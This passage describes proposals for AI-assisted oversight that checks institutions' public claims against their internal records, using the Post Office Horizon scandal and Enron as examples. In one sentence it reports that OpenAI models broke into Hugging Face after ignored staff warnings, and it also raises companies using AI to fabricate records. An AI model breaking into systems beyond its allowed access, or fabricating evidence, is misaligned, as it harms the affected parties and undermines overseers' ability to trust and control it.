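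Tools that let the public check powerful institutions may satisfy both aims. Forethought calls one version structured transparency for democratic oversight. An AI system would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report any serious mismatch without releasing the records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that better oversight could have prevented.

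AI developers would be natural subjects for such a system. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. An overseer with access to internal messages might have noticed the warnings in time.

Existing oversight bodies could start with records they are already entitled to see, and builders could test the software on old cases such as Enron, whose internal emails are now public. Continuous access to a company's records would probably require new laws, which the company might resist. The system could damage reputations unfairly by treating ordinary mistakes as deception. A company could also use AI to fabricate records, so the overseer would need the same protection against false evidence as an arms inspector does.
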